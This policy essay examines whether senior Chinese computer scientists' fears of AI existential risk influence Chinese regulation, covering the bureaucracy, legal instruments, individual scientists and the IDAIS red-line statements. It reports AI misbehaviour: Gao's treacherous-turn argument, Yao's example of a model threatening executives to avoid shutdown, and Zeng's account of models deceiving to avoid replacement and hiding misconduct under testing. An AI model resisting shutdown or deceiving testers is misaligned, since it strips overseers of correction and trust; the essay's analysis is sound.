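# Chinese scientists' concern about AI existential risk and its influence on Chinese regulation

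## How China makes AI policy, and what its words for AI safety mean

Several of China's most senior computer scientists, some of whom advise the Chinese state, warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control or threaten human survival. The usual name for this danger is existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable AI models, so it matters whether the officials who regulate those companies share the scientists' concern and, if they do, whether the scientists helped cause it.

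The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) argued that the Communist Party listens to elite scientists who fear existential risk, but that most security officials, whom the magazine calls "securocrats", see falling behind the United States as the greater danger. According to the magazine, this disagreement has started a turf war among regulators, which pushed a planned national AI law off the government's agenda.

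The evidence for these claims is uneven. For the scientists' influence, The Economist cites a letter that Xi Jinping, China's leader, sent in June 2024 to Andrew Yao, a winner of computing's Turing Award, and a party document a month later that listed AI risks next to biohazards and natural disasters. It gives the claim about security officials one sentence and names nobody. Sheehan (2024) made a similar claim that same week in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, but about the leadership in general: that China's leaders worry at least as much about falling further behind America as about safety. The two accounts may not be fully independent, since The Economist quotes Matt Sheehan, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington.

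### Who decides

The Communist Party sets the direction, and state bodies write most of the rules. The party's top bodies are the Politburo, which has about two dozen senior leaders, and its smaller Standing Committee, led by Xi. The much larger Central Committee meets in full sessions called plenums and issues long policy documents, which lower-level officials read closely for instructions. The State Council, roughly a cabinet, runs the ministries. The National People's Congress, the legislature, passes laws, many of them through its own Standing Committee.

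Most AI rules come from a level below all of these. The fullest recent guide is Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the May 2026 summit between Xi and Donald Trump. Sheehan warns that outsiders find the internal politics very hard to read and that parts of the guide are informed speculation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from mid-2026, gives a similar account.

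| Body | What it does on AI |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates the internet and data; lead author and enforcer of the binding AI rules |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy; coordinates AI policy across ministries; leads the "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Promotes industrial uses; co-signs CAC rules and does much of the technical work behind them |
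| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Steers and funds research; advises leaders on where the science is heading |
| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Civilian intelligence; takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities |
| Ministry of Public Security | Police; handles cybercrime and network security |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Conducts AI diplomacy |
| National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) | Standards body under the CAC; writes much of the detailed AI guidance |
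| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Research institute under MIIT; tests AI models and helps to set standards |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Network of existing institutions, launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes |

The NDRC apparently took on its coordinating role in the months after ChatGPT appeared. The leadership never announced the role, and Sheehan could not establish how it works or how well. Sources differ on where the CAC sits. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, places it directly under the party's Propaganda Department, while Sheehan and Asia Society describe it as the office of a party commission on cyberspace, now under Cai Qi, who is also Xi's chief of staff. The CAC is in any case linked to the Propaganda Department through its head, Zhuang Rongwen,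 who is a deputy head of the department. Under either description, the main AI regulator is close to the party's top leaders, and its core job is controlling what people read.

Xi set the general direction of China's early AI rules, and nobody would go against a wish he expressed. But Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, found no sign that he managed the rules in detail. State media did not describe him as directing them, and many provisions can be traced to think tanks and academics. Xi may be more involved now that AI is a subject of Politburo meetings and summits.

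### What binds and what does not

Chinese policy documents differ enormously in force, and foreign readers often miss the difference. From strongest to weakest, the instruments run:

1. Law, which the legislature passes. The proposed AI law would belong here.
2. State Council regulation, which the premier signs.
3. Ministry rule. The CAC's rules on algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots have this rank.
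4. Mandatory standard, a technical requirement that companies have to meet.
5. Recommended standard, which the state merely encourages companies to adopt.
6. Framework, which is guidance. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is the important one.

The top half of the ladder comes from China Daily's English text of the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). The distinction between the two kinds of standard comes from Article 2 of the *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), as published by LexisNexis China.

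The Legislation Law limits how far a ministry can regulate AI on its own. Under Article 91, a ministry cannot add to anyone's obligations unless a law, or a State Council regulation, decision or order, gives it grounds. A regulator that wanted to require developers to test their models for loss of control (AI acting outside human oversight in a way people cannot stop or reverse) would therefore need such grounds. Without an AI law, it would have to look for them in statutes with other main purposes, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Under Article 92, when a matter falls to two or more departments, they must either issue a rule jointly or ask the State Council to regulate. Ministry rules rank equally, so no ministry can overrule another, and disputes that ministries cannot settle go to the State Council.

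Standards matter more than their place on the list suggests. Before a chatbot can legally launch in China, it must go through a CAC filing, which requires meeting the CAC's standards, according to China Media Project. Guidance can also be turned into standards. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point out that TC260 published a draft plan for standards to implement its framework only four months after the framework's first version, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force before the second version appeared.

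Party documents are not part of this hierarchy, but they often come before regulation. In December 2020 a Central Committee document became the first party policy document to call specifically for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The CAC issued binding rules on both within two years. A sentence in a party text can therefore lead to a regulation, though it can also go years without producing one.

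### How scientists reach officials

Sheehan argues that senior academics often have a stronger voice in policy debates in China than their peers do in the United States. They tend to fill the government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them as policy develops. Company bosses are less eager, or less able, to shape the debate in public.

China's most prestigious title for scientists is academician, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering confer. The title gives scientists standing with officials but doesn't protect them from politics. Asia Society records that Liu Guozhi, a former head of the military's science and technology commission, disappeared from the Academy of Sciences' list of academicians in March 2026, during purges in the armed forces.

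Expert committees are a more direct route. The most relevant is the national expert committee on AI governance, attached to MOST and chaired by Xue Lan, a technology policy scholar at Tsinghua University. It issued principles for AI governance in 2019 and ethical norms in 2021, including the norm that humans should keep control of AI. The committee is the scientists' most formal route into policymaking, but MOST now has only an indirect part in writing AI rules. MOST led the early push for mandatory ethics reviews of sensitive research, and MIIT took the lead when those reviews became a final regulation in 2025.

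Roughly every six weeks, the Politburo holds a study session on a single topic, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese documents. One or more outside experts lecture, and Xi gives a speech. Two sessions up to April 2025 dealt with AI. Gao Wen, an academician at Peking University who also sat on a committee for carrying out the national AI development plan, presented at the first in October 2018, as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) records. Zheng Nanning, a pattern recognition expert at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured at the second, according to Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI*.

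These dates are hard to reconcile with part of The Economist's case, which is that AI risks became a subject of study sessions for party leaders shortly after March 2024. The Politburo held no session on AI that year, so the claim must refer to other meetings, or to sessions on other topics that touched on AI. The Economist also didn't include Zheng among the worried scientists it named. An invitation to lecture shows that the party values a scientist's expertise, but not that the lecture was about losing control of AI.

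The legislature has its own lecture series. Tan Tieniu, a senior figure from the Academy of Sciences, spoke to the legislature's Standing Committee in a lecture titled *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*. The Legislation Law also lets drafters invite specialists to help write a technical bill.

State-backed laboratories give officials access to people who can examine a model. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence are the best known, and in February 2025 Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a Beijing institute devoted to AI safety and governance. Asia Society complains that the laboratories can assess a model but cannot order anyone to change it. They do help write standards, which may be the closest their scientists come to drafting rules themselves. Sheehan and Singer found leading research labs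 and universities in the acknowledgements of TC260's framework, alongside Alibaba and Huawei.

### Anquan and "controllable"

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". The context often doesn't make clear which is meant, so some translators write "safety/security".

A comment by Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, is a clear example of the safety sense. Hong said in 2025 that a new principle in TC260's framework was meant to guard against runaway risks to human survival and keep AI under human control, China Daily reported.

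The national standard on generative AI that came into effect in November 2025 is an example of "safety" used in the sense of security. CSET translates its title as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which could also describe a standard on keeping AI under human control. According to China Media Project, developers must guard against 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Some of the other risks would be familiar to a Western regulator. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. A body that helped draft the standard also helped write a set of sample questions, which trefat talk of Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity.

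China Media Project concludes that Western researchers have partly imagined a convergence between Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 also had input into this standard. Sheehan and Singer are more hopeful. They see real attention to extreme risks in the 2025 framework, though they agree that control of political content has driven the binding rules so far. The two positions are closer than they sound, because both kinds of document come from bodies under the CAC, and the same officials can worry about Taiwan and about runaway AI. The word *anquan* in a title is therefore almost no evidence of whether a document addresses extreme risks, which has to be judged from the harms it lists.

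"Controllable" (可控) may be even more misleading. For years it mostly meant not depending on foreign suppliers. According to The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017), Chinese banking rules of September 2014 demanded "secure and controllable" technology, which meant that certain software and hardware had to be under Chinese intellectual property and use government-certified encryption. Brookings' *China as a “Cyber Great Power”* (2021) describes the same idea in telecommunications, where officials wanted "independent and controllable" networks because they distrusted foreign ones. The concern about foreign suppliers persists. MLex reported that Wang Lihong, a CAC official, called for less reliance on imported chips while setting out measures for AI security governance.

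The word can also mean that engineers and operators can stop an AI system, or that the party keeps political control of the technology. Xi used two of the senses at the April 2025 study session. In CSET's translation of the official account, he called for an "autonomously controllable" AI system alongside mastery of high-end chips and foundational software, which is the supplier sense. Beijing Review reported that he also called for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". That sounds much more like technical control, although Sheehan had read earlier uses of this stock phrase as being about national security and sovereign control. Whether a quotation from Xi on controllable AI could be evidence of fear of rogue machines therefore depends on which part of the speech it comes from.

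### The content rules of 2021 to 2023

China's first binding AI rules were about speech. The CAC and three other agencies issued rules on recommendation algorithms in December 2021. These grew out of a party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance, whose news apps used software instead of editors to choose what people saw. The rules required platforms to promote mainstream values, adjust their lists of trending topics by hand, enter their algorithms in a new government registry and assess their own *anquan*. Rules on deepfakes followed on 25 November 2022 and required labels and real-name registration. ChatGPT came out five days later, and by April 2023 the CAC had drafted a third set of rules, for chatbots. The draft required both training data and output to be "true and accurate", a standard no developer of language models could have met. The final version in July 2023 was far milder. The Economist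 observed that regulators in this period worried about chatbots saying the wrong thing about the party, not about advanced models slipping out of human control.

Still, these rules gave the CAC a registry, a system of testing before release, and officials with some practice at questioning AI companies, all of which it could use to address other risks. The rules also showed that outsiders could influence what went into a Chinese regulation. Sheehan credits the clauses protecting workers scheduled by algorithms to academics and journalists who documented the lives of food delivery workers. The technology company Tencent got the term "deep synthesis" into the deepfake rules in place of the more alarming "deepfakes".

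### Telling influence from coincidence

If a phrase in an official document resembles a warning that a scientist gave a year earlier, that alone is little proof that the scientist influenced the document, since companies, foreign governments and rival ministries were all pushing phrases of their own. Four questions help in judging influence, and a good case to try them on is the softening of the chatbot rules in 2023, which *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes.

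1. Did the wording or the proposal come from the scientists? In 2023 it came partly from scholars, at least. They held roundtables and published specific amendments, and the final text reflected many of them.
2. Was there a channel to the decision? There was. The CAC often drafts with the help of outside experts, and it had asked for public comment. Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly for similar changes.
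3. Which body gained, and which resisted? The NDRC gained. It signed the final rules second, after the CAC and ahead of five other agencies, and in China the order of signatures is a rough measure of rank. The CAC had to give up much of its own draft.
4. What other cause could explain the result? Here there is plenty. Growth had fallen to 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and ChatGPT had just shown how far behind Chinese companies were.

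The scholars probably supplied much of the wording, while the slump and the shock of ChatGPT gave officials a reason to accept it. The scholars were also asking for lighter rules when the leadership wanted growth, whereas scientists who fear loss of control usually ask for stricter rules.

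## What senior Chinese scientists say about existential risk

Most of the evidence that China's scientific elite fears for human survival comes from five people: Gao Wen, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Their individual statements differ more than their joint statements suggest. Gao, who has probably had the best access to the leadership, has mostly not joined the joint statements.

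### Gao Wen

Gao lectured to the Politburo on AI in 2018. In 2024 Sheehan described him as the director of a major AI laboratory, a dean at Peking University and a member of several high-level bodies that advise the government on science and technology.

In 2021 Gao, Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and five co-authors published a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the whole range of intellectual tasks instead of one narrow kind. Their argument goes roughly like this:

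1. People can control the first version of an AGI well enough, because they design it.
2. At some point the system becomes able to design AI by itself. It then sets the rules of its own further development, probably more efficiently than people could, and each improvement speeds up the next. The usual name for this is recursive self-improvement, and for the runaway version an "intelligence explosion".
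3. The system ends up far beyond human understanding. Nobody can read its aims from its internal workings, which are opaque even in today's much simpler models.
4. Testing doesn't solve the problem. A capable system can adapt its behaviour to its situation, so good conduct in early tests is poor evidence of how it will act later. It might obey while it is weak and stop once it is strong, a scenario that specialists call the "treacherous turn".
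5. If an intelligence explosion does happen, therefore, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

Gao and his co-authors were making a conditional claim. They gave no date for AGI, and they listed the views of scientists who thought it was decades away or that nobody should be working on it. They also wanted a controlled intelligence explosion rather than none at all.

They proposed countermeasures for two stages. While AGI is still a research problem, they recommended work on understanding how models reach their outputs, explicit rules that limit what a system may do, outside monitoring that can interrupt it, and common standards for model design, training, data and security. Once AGI is in use, they saw the main task as giving it motives that it would keep after surpassing its makers. Developers could write the motives as rules, train the system to limit its own ambitions,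 make a well-meaning agent more intelligent, or have the AI work out the right norms by a procedure that people choose. They also wanted AGI to serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative, although elsewhere in the paper they recommended AI that learns how to learn.

Much of this comes from *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, including the treacherous turn and the four ways of choosing motives. Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* criticizes the paper for calling evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give AI human values, then concluding a paragraph later that reproducing human values would require simulating a whole brain. That criticism seems right, and the paper isn't much of a research plan. It is useful as evidence because it appeared more than a year before ChatGPT and Gao's name is on it, at a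 time when, by the paper's own account, Chinese researchers paid little attention to AGI's dangers.

Gao later took the warning to a political audience. In November and December 2023, he wrote two articles for newspapers under the Central Party School and the party's Propaganda Department, according to *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), a report from the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI. He raised the possibility that AGI could lead to the "extinction of humanity" and called for AI to be safe, controllable and aligned, meaning that it pursues what people intend. Few other public documents come this close to a scientist directly warning party officials that AI might cause human extinction.

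He also worries about the small share of Chinese data in the world's datasets for large models, which he put at 1.3% in March 2025 (Fu, 2025, *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*).

### Andrew Yao

Yao has the greatest scientific reputation of the five. Born in China, he spent thirty years at American universities before returning in 2004 to Tsinghua University in Beijing. There he created the "Yao Class", a tiny, very selective programme whose graduates have founded several leading AI companies. He is now dean of Tsinghua's College of AI and of its institute for interdisciplinary information sciences. Sheehan called him perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, and said he began speaking publicly about AI safety around 2020 and did so markedly more in 2023. Xi's letter of June 2024 is the clearest sign of Yao's political standing.

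His most quoted remark dates from the following month. The Economist reported that Yao had called AI a greater existential danger to humans than nuclear or biological weapons. That report deserves some caution, because two accounts of his remarks at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in early July are much milder. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024) records a keynote in which he listed "existential threats" among the risks of large models, discussed how such models memorise private data, and called for urgent work on alignment. Sun (2024), in *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder*, reports him saying that nobody can predict what machines will do once they have enough computing power. Neither account includes the comparison with weapons. Yao may well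 have made it on another occasion, but the milder remarks are better documented.

In June 2025 he again spoke of "existential risks" from large language models, and this time he gave an example, reported by Fu, of a model that had tried to avoid being shut down by sending threatening emails to company executives. This sounds very much like a staged test that Anthropic, an American AI developer, had published the month before, in which the company and the emails were invented. Even so, unlike the argument in Gao's paper, his argument appeals to something a model did and not only to what a future model might do.

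Yao spoke at WAIC again on 18 July 2026. Wang (2026), in *知名院士，发出警醒* ("Famous academician sounds a warning"), reported that he warned about being left behind. Yao said that AI in five years would be nothing like today's, and that the crucial question was how people and AI tools could form better teams. He said even Tsinghua and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would stay at the frontier only if their teachers and students adapted fast. At another session, he predicted a breakthrough in education within three to five years. Wang's article doesn't include any comments from him on existential risk.

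He probably hasn't changed his mind by much. The forum was about AI in science, so catastrophe wasn't the obvious topic, and three months earlier he had signed an international statement that still mentioned loss of control. But that statement put other dangers first, which is better evidence of a change in emphasis than one optimistic panel.

### Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi

Zhang Ya-Qin is a former president of Baidu, the search and AI company, and the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. His standing comes more from business and academia than from government posts. He wants companies to reserve a minimum share of their money or staff for safety. Zhou, Ng and Tse report that he, the investor Kai-Fu Lee and Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, named figures between 10% and 20%. In the joint texts that Zhang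 Ya-Qin has signed, the proposed share is a third.

Xue chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, which gives him the most formal policymaking role of the five. He is also the mildest of them when he speaks alone. In Xinmin Evening News' *以善治促善智* (2024), a July interview with the Shanghai newspaper, he said China had built a relatively complete system for getting the most benefit from AI at the least risk. He cited an analysis in which AI helped with 134 of the United Nations' 169 development targets, and recommended more dialogue between governments on safety. The interview gives little sign that six weeks earlier he had co-written a paper in *Science* warning of an irreversible loss of human control.

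Zeng, who heads his own AI safety institute in Beijing and has served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, is the bluntest. The Economist cited his view that AGI would eventually see humans as humans see ants. He made the argument more fully in an interview with People's Daily, the newspaper of the party's Central Committee, republished as *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng). He distinguished AGI, a broadly useful tool at around human level, from superintelligence, which would surpass people in every respect and be close to a living thing. He said we might hope for a "super-altruistic" superintelligence, but asked what would happen if it turned out "super-evil". He pointed to research in which current models deceived people to avoid being replaced, and hid misconduct when they detected that they were being tested. He mainly fears that a small mismatch between a superintelligence's goals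 and human values would become catastrophic as its abilities grew.

China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) has closely matching text in English, under the words "better slow than sorry". Editors who answer to the party evidently thought the subject was safe to print for readers in China and abroad.

Zeng also has a connection to the main AI regulator, the CAC. In November 2025 he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. The report's contributors, around 40 experts, warned of risks to "even human survival" and proposed international emergency procedures that could suspend experiments and stop the deployment of a model. However, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* noted that the official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions hardly mentioned AI and left out AI safety.

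### The joint statements

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng signed it. That October Zhang and Yao joined Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, in starting the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of closed meetings that has produced most of the later joint texts.

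Participants at the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, agreed on five "red lines", things no AI system should do, whoever built it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines them as follows.

| Red line | What it forbids an AI system to do |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, which includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability |
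| Power seeking | Take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions |
| Cyberattacks | Carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm |
| Deception | Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines |

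Regulators would need much more precise definitions of words like "unduly" and "substantially" before they could apply them, and the signatories asked for research into how to test whether AI systems cross the lines. They put the burden of proof on developers. They also wanted governments to register models and training runs above a certain size or capability, and to close their markets to countries without matching rules. Both governments and developers, they said, should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

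Thirteen of the 24 signatories in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* came from China. Besides Yao, Zhang, Xue and Zeng, they included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, three leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, and ByteDance's head of research, who signed in a personal capacity. The next day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials. The organisers reported that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but named none of them.

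Two months later, *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio et al., 2024), whose co-authors included Yao, Zhang, Xue and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who is the best known of the scientists warning about AI. In Venice that September, Yao, Xue and Zeng signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* for China. Under the statement, developers of the most advanced models would have to show the authorities in their own country that their systems would not cross the red lines.

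The Shanghai statement of July 2025 concentrates on deception. Its signatories said some existing systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' safety measures. They called for governments to require safety tests before release and monitoring afterwards, for global red lines that outsiders could verify, and for research into systems that are safe by design. Yao, Zhang, Xue and Fu signed again. Two people from the industry ministry's CAICT also signed, which gave the statement closer ties to the government's own technical staff than the Beijing text had. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the meeting, which his laboratory co-hosted, but he isn't listed as a signatory.

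Two broader appeals followed that autumn. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 but did not settle what those should forbid. It also carries a supporting statement from Zeng. In October the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Zeng's People's Daily interview began with this statement, and he explained the signatories' fears with evident sympathy.

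The emphasis shifted toward misuse in April 2026, when IDAIS met in London. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that Yao and Zhang signed. The declaration focuses on criminals, terrorists and lone individuals using AI for cyberattacks and, a little later, biological attacks. It lists loss of control at the end, among future risks. In the full text, which appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the signatories predicted that people with minimal means would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. They called for a legal agreement requiring testing before release, and delays where necessary.

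The simplest explanation for the shift is that the cyber danger had become real. The signatories wrote that the best models could by then find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Diplomacy may also have played a part. The declaration gives the United States and China a particular responsibility to coordinate, and both governments can worry about terrorists with hacking tools without believing that AI could go rogue.

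### Zhu Songchun and the case for going faster

Zhu directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and is a delegate to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the state's main advisory assembly. In March 2023 he proposed there that China pursue AGI as today's "two bombs, one satellite", the programme under Mao that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. Few comparisons carry more weight with Chinese officials. The comparison implies that AGI will decide a country's place in the world, and that the state should therefore concentrate money and talent on it.

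Zhu doesn't think China should copy American chatbots on a larger scale. Fu reported that he has described the AI field as "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance", and complained that the fuss over large models has pushed basic research aside. In a speech to delegates of the same assembly, which Zhou, Ng and Tse describe, Zhu also raised the risk of losing control of AI. He called for giving AGI a value system and a cognitive structure, a "heart" in the machine, so that it would share human norms.

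Zhu and Gao agree that AGI is possible and could get out of hand. They disagree about whether its makers can build in the right values and know that they have succeeded. Gao's paper gives two reasons for doubt, which are that no list of rules covers every situation and that a clever system can pass its tests without having the right values. If those doubts are justified, an all-out national programme would bring China to the dangerous point sooner. If Zhu is right, holding back would leave AGI to foreign companies using what he considers a worse method. No experiment has settled this, although the deception that Zeng and the Shanghai signatories cite is some evidence against Zhu's confidence, at least for language models.

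### Scientists who doubt the technology, or worry about something else

Other senior figures think the discussion gives current AI too much credit. Mei Hong, a professor at Peking University and former president of the China Computer Federation, argues that people generalise from isolated successes and promise too much. Sun Weimin, the CAC's chief engineer, said in April 2025 that large models still had a considerable way to go before they could serve as real production tools. Fu collects these and many similar remarks, and treats scepticism about large language models as the prevailing view among Chinese experts.

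Sun's point has become less convincing. A year later, the London signatories wrote that leading models finish in hours coding work that would take teams of experts weeks. The deeper objection, that systems trained on text will never amount to general intelligence, is harder to refute with such examples, but each one makes it less safe to rely on. People can also doubt language models without dismissing existential risk, as Zhu does in worrying about AGI.

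Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, was already describing AI's flaws as an immediate worry before ChatGPT, pointing to biased algorithms and deepfake fraud. In 2022 he told an audience that researchers had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost control of rudimentary ones. He meant that engineers cannot reliably predict or explain what neural networks do. Logogram, which traces his views, notes that he is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products. Zhang has since warned about superintelligence as well. He thinks some loss of control is unavoidable, because a machine that obeys completely cannot be very intelligent.

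CAICT researchers put present harms first more formally, in a November 2025 report that ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. They judged loss of control over AGI to be very severe but unlikely in the near term, so they gave it medium-to-low priority, below leaks of personal data from chatbots in certain industries. They still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation, according to Concordia AI. Two CAICT staff had signed the Shanghai statement four months earlier. Their signing is consistent with the ranking, since a person can think a danger both terrible and remote, but it was evidently a poor guide to their institute's priorities.

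Even the scientists who are worried show little support for slowing down. Huang Tiejun, Gao's co-author, signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. By mid-2025 he preferred to speed up defences, saying that nobody should blunt a spear for fear of its sharpness when they could build a stronger shield. Zhou Bowen wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate. Sun reported his complaint at WAIC in 2024 that only 1% of the world's resources went to alignment or safety.

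### What surveys can add

Survey evidence on Chinese AI researchers' views is poor. Writing in November 2025, Fu called a survey published in March 2023 the latest available and summarised it in one line, saying that most experts took a negative view of developing large language models. He did not give the sample size or the questions, and he noted that the data predate China's first chatbots. He credited the survey to "CLAI Research", apparently the Center for Long-term AI, whose founding director is Zeng Yi. The experts may have thought language models dangerous or a waste of money, so the survey does not show what share of Chinese researchers fear extinction.

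More data is available on the general public, who seem optimistic about AI. The accounting firm KPMG surveyed 47 countries in 2025 and found that 69% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. *Where are China's AI doomers?*, a New York Times article that the Malaysian newspaper The Star republished in 2026, attributes the difference to useful everyday products, official promotion and decades of rapid modernisation that most people experienced as progress.

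People can have this kind of optimism and still fear catastrophe. In a March 2024 poll by The Paper, a state-backed news outlet, 63% agreed that AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. More than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35, and it isn't clear what they took "loss of control" to mean. Zhou, Ng and Tse concluded, with heavy caveats about the data, that Chinese people seem to think AI could cause extinction but that the risk is controllable. Some parents told The New York Times that they let their children use AI toys because they trust the government not to permit anything harmful. Yao and Zeng, by contrast, are not confident that anyone knows how to control the most advanced systems.

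### From a few signatories to "the scientific elite"

The joint statements make the group look larger than it is. Across the first four IDAIS meetings, about 25 people from China signed at least one text, and only Yao signed all four. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an international agenda for AI safety research, has a 14-member steering committee that includes Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Zhou Bowen. It also includes Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, who signed the Shanghai statement, co-wrote the 2024 report on Chinese AI safety and helped translate Gao's 2021 paper into English. Much of what foreigners know about Chinese concern comes through this small circle. The information may still be accurate, but organisers invite people who are likely to agree, and scientists who dismiss the subject have little reason to attend.

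MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists Xue, Zeng and Yao together as having voiced concern about AI's deadly potential. MIRI is an American institute that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence, so it has reason to welcome such concern. The list is accurate, but it doesn't show how much Zeng's remarks about ants differ from Xue's about development targets. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua, is warier. Dong described scientists and policymakers from China and the West nodding gravely as Hinton warned WAIC about human survival, and called their consensus only apparent.

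Political limits on speech could bias the record in either direction. Logogram argues that Chinese experts avoid contradicting party policy and sometimes repeat messages on instruction, but have real freedom where the leadership is undecided. Some may talk about AI safety mainly to join a global class of farsighted scientists. They are unlikely to be trying to fool foreigners, since many of the speeches were given in Chinese to Chinese audiences and weren't publicized abroad. Other researchers may be worried but keeping quiet. The New York Times reported that censors had removed posts about crashes of self-driving vehicles and that officials promoting AI as an economic engine may be silencing pessimists. The early statements are probably the most sincere, because nobody had much to gain from raising the subject when Yao began doing so around 2020 and Gao published in 2021. After Xi's letter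 to Yao, a senior scientist could warn about AI risk fairly safely.

However, a handful of researchers whom officials consult can influence policy more than thousands whom they don't, and Gao is the strongest example. He signed none of the first four IDAIS statements, so the organisers' choice of guests cannot explain his views. He had already addressed the Politburo on AI when he co-wrote the 2021 paper, and he wrote about extinction in party newspapers. Still, "the scientific elite" is too broad a term for Gao, Yao and a couple of dozen colleagues, because Zhu, Mei and Zhang Bo are just as senior and emphasise other issues.

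## How the party leadership came to speak of losing control of AI

China's leaders have called for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" since at least 2018, usually without explaining what could go wrong. In July 2026 Xi told an international audience in Shanghai that measures against losing control of AI had to keep improving. The party's language changed over two years, in a handful of texts. Most of those texts are vague about the danger, and it is even harder to tell who persuaded the leadership to mention it.

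### The 2024 resolution and its study guide

At its third plenum in July 2024, the Central Committee adopted a long resolution on reform. One clause called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in Sheehan's wording. The clause is in the chapter on national security, in a passage on public security that also covers disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biological hazards. It comes directly after a mention of cybersecurity.

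The Economist took the clause to be about AI's potential to endanger humans. The clause's place in the list gives that reading some support, because most of the hazards listed near it kill people. But *anquan* can mean either safety or security, and the CAC routinely handles cybersecurity, so an official could also have read the clause as an instruction to protect AI systems from hackers. The drafters did not name a particular danger or a responsible agency.

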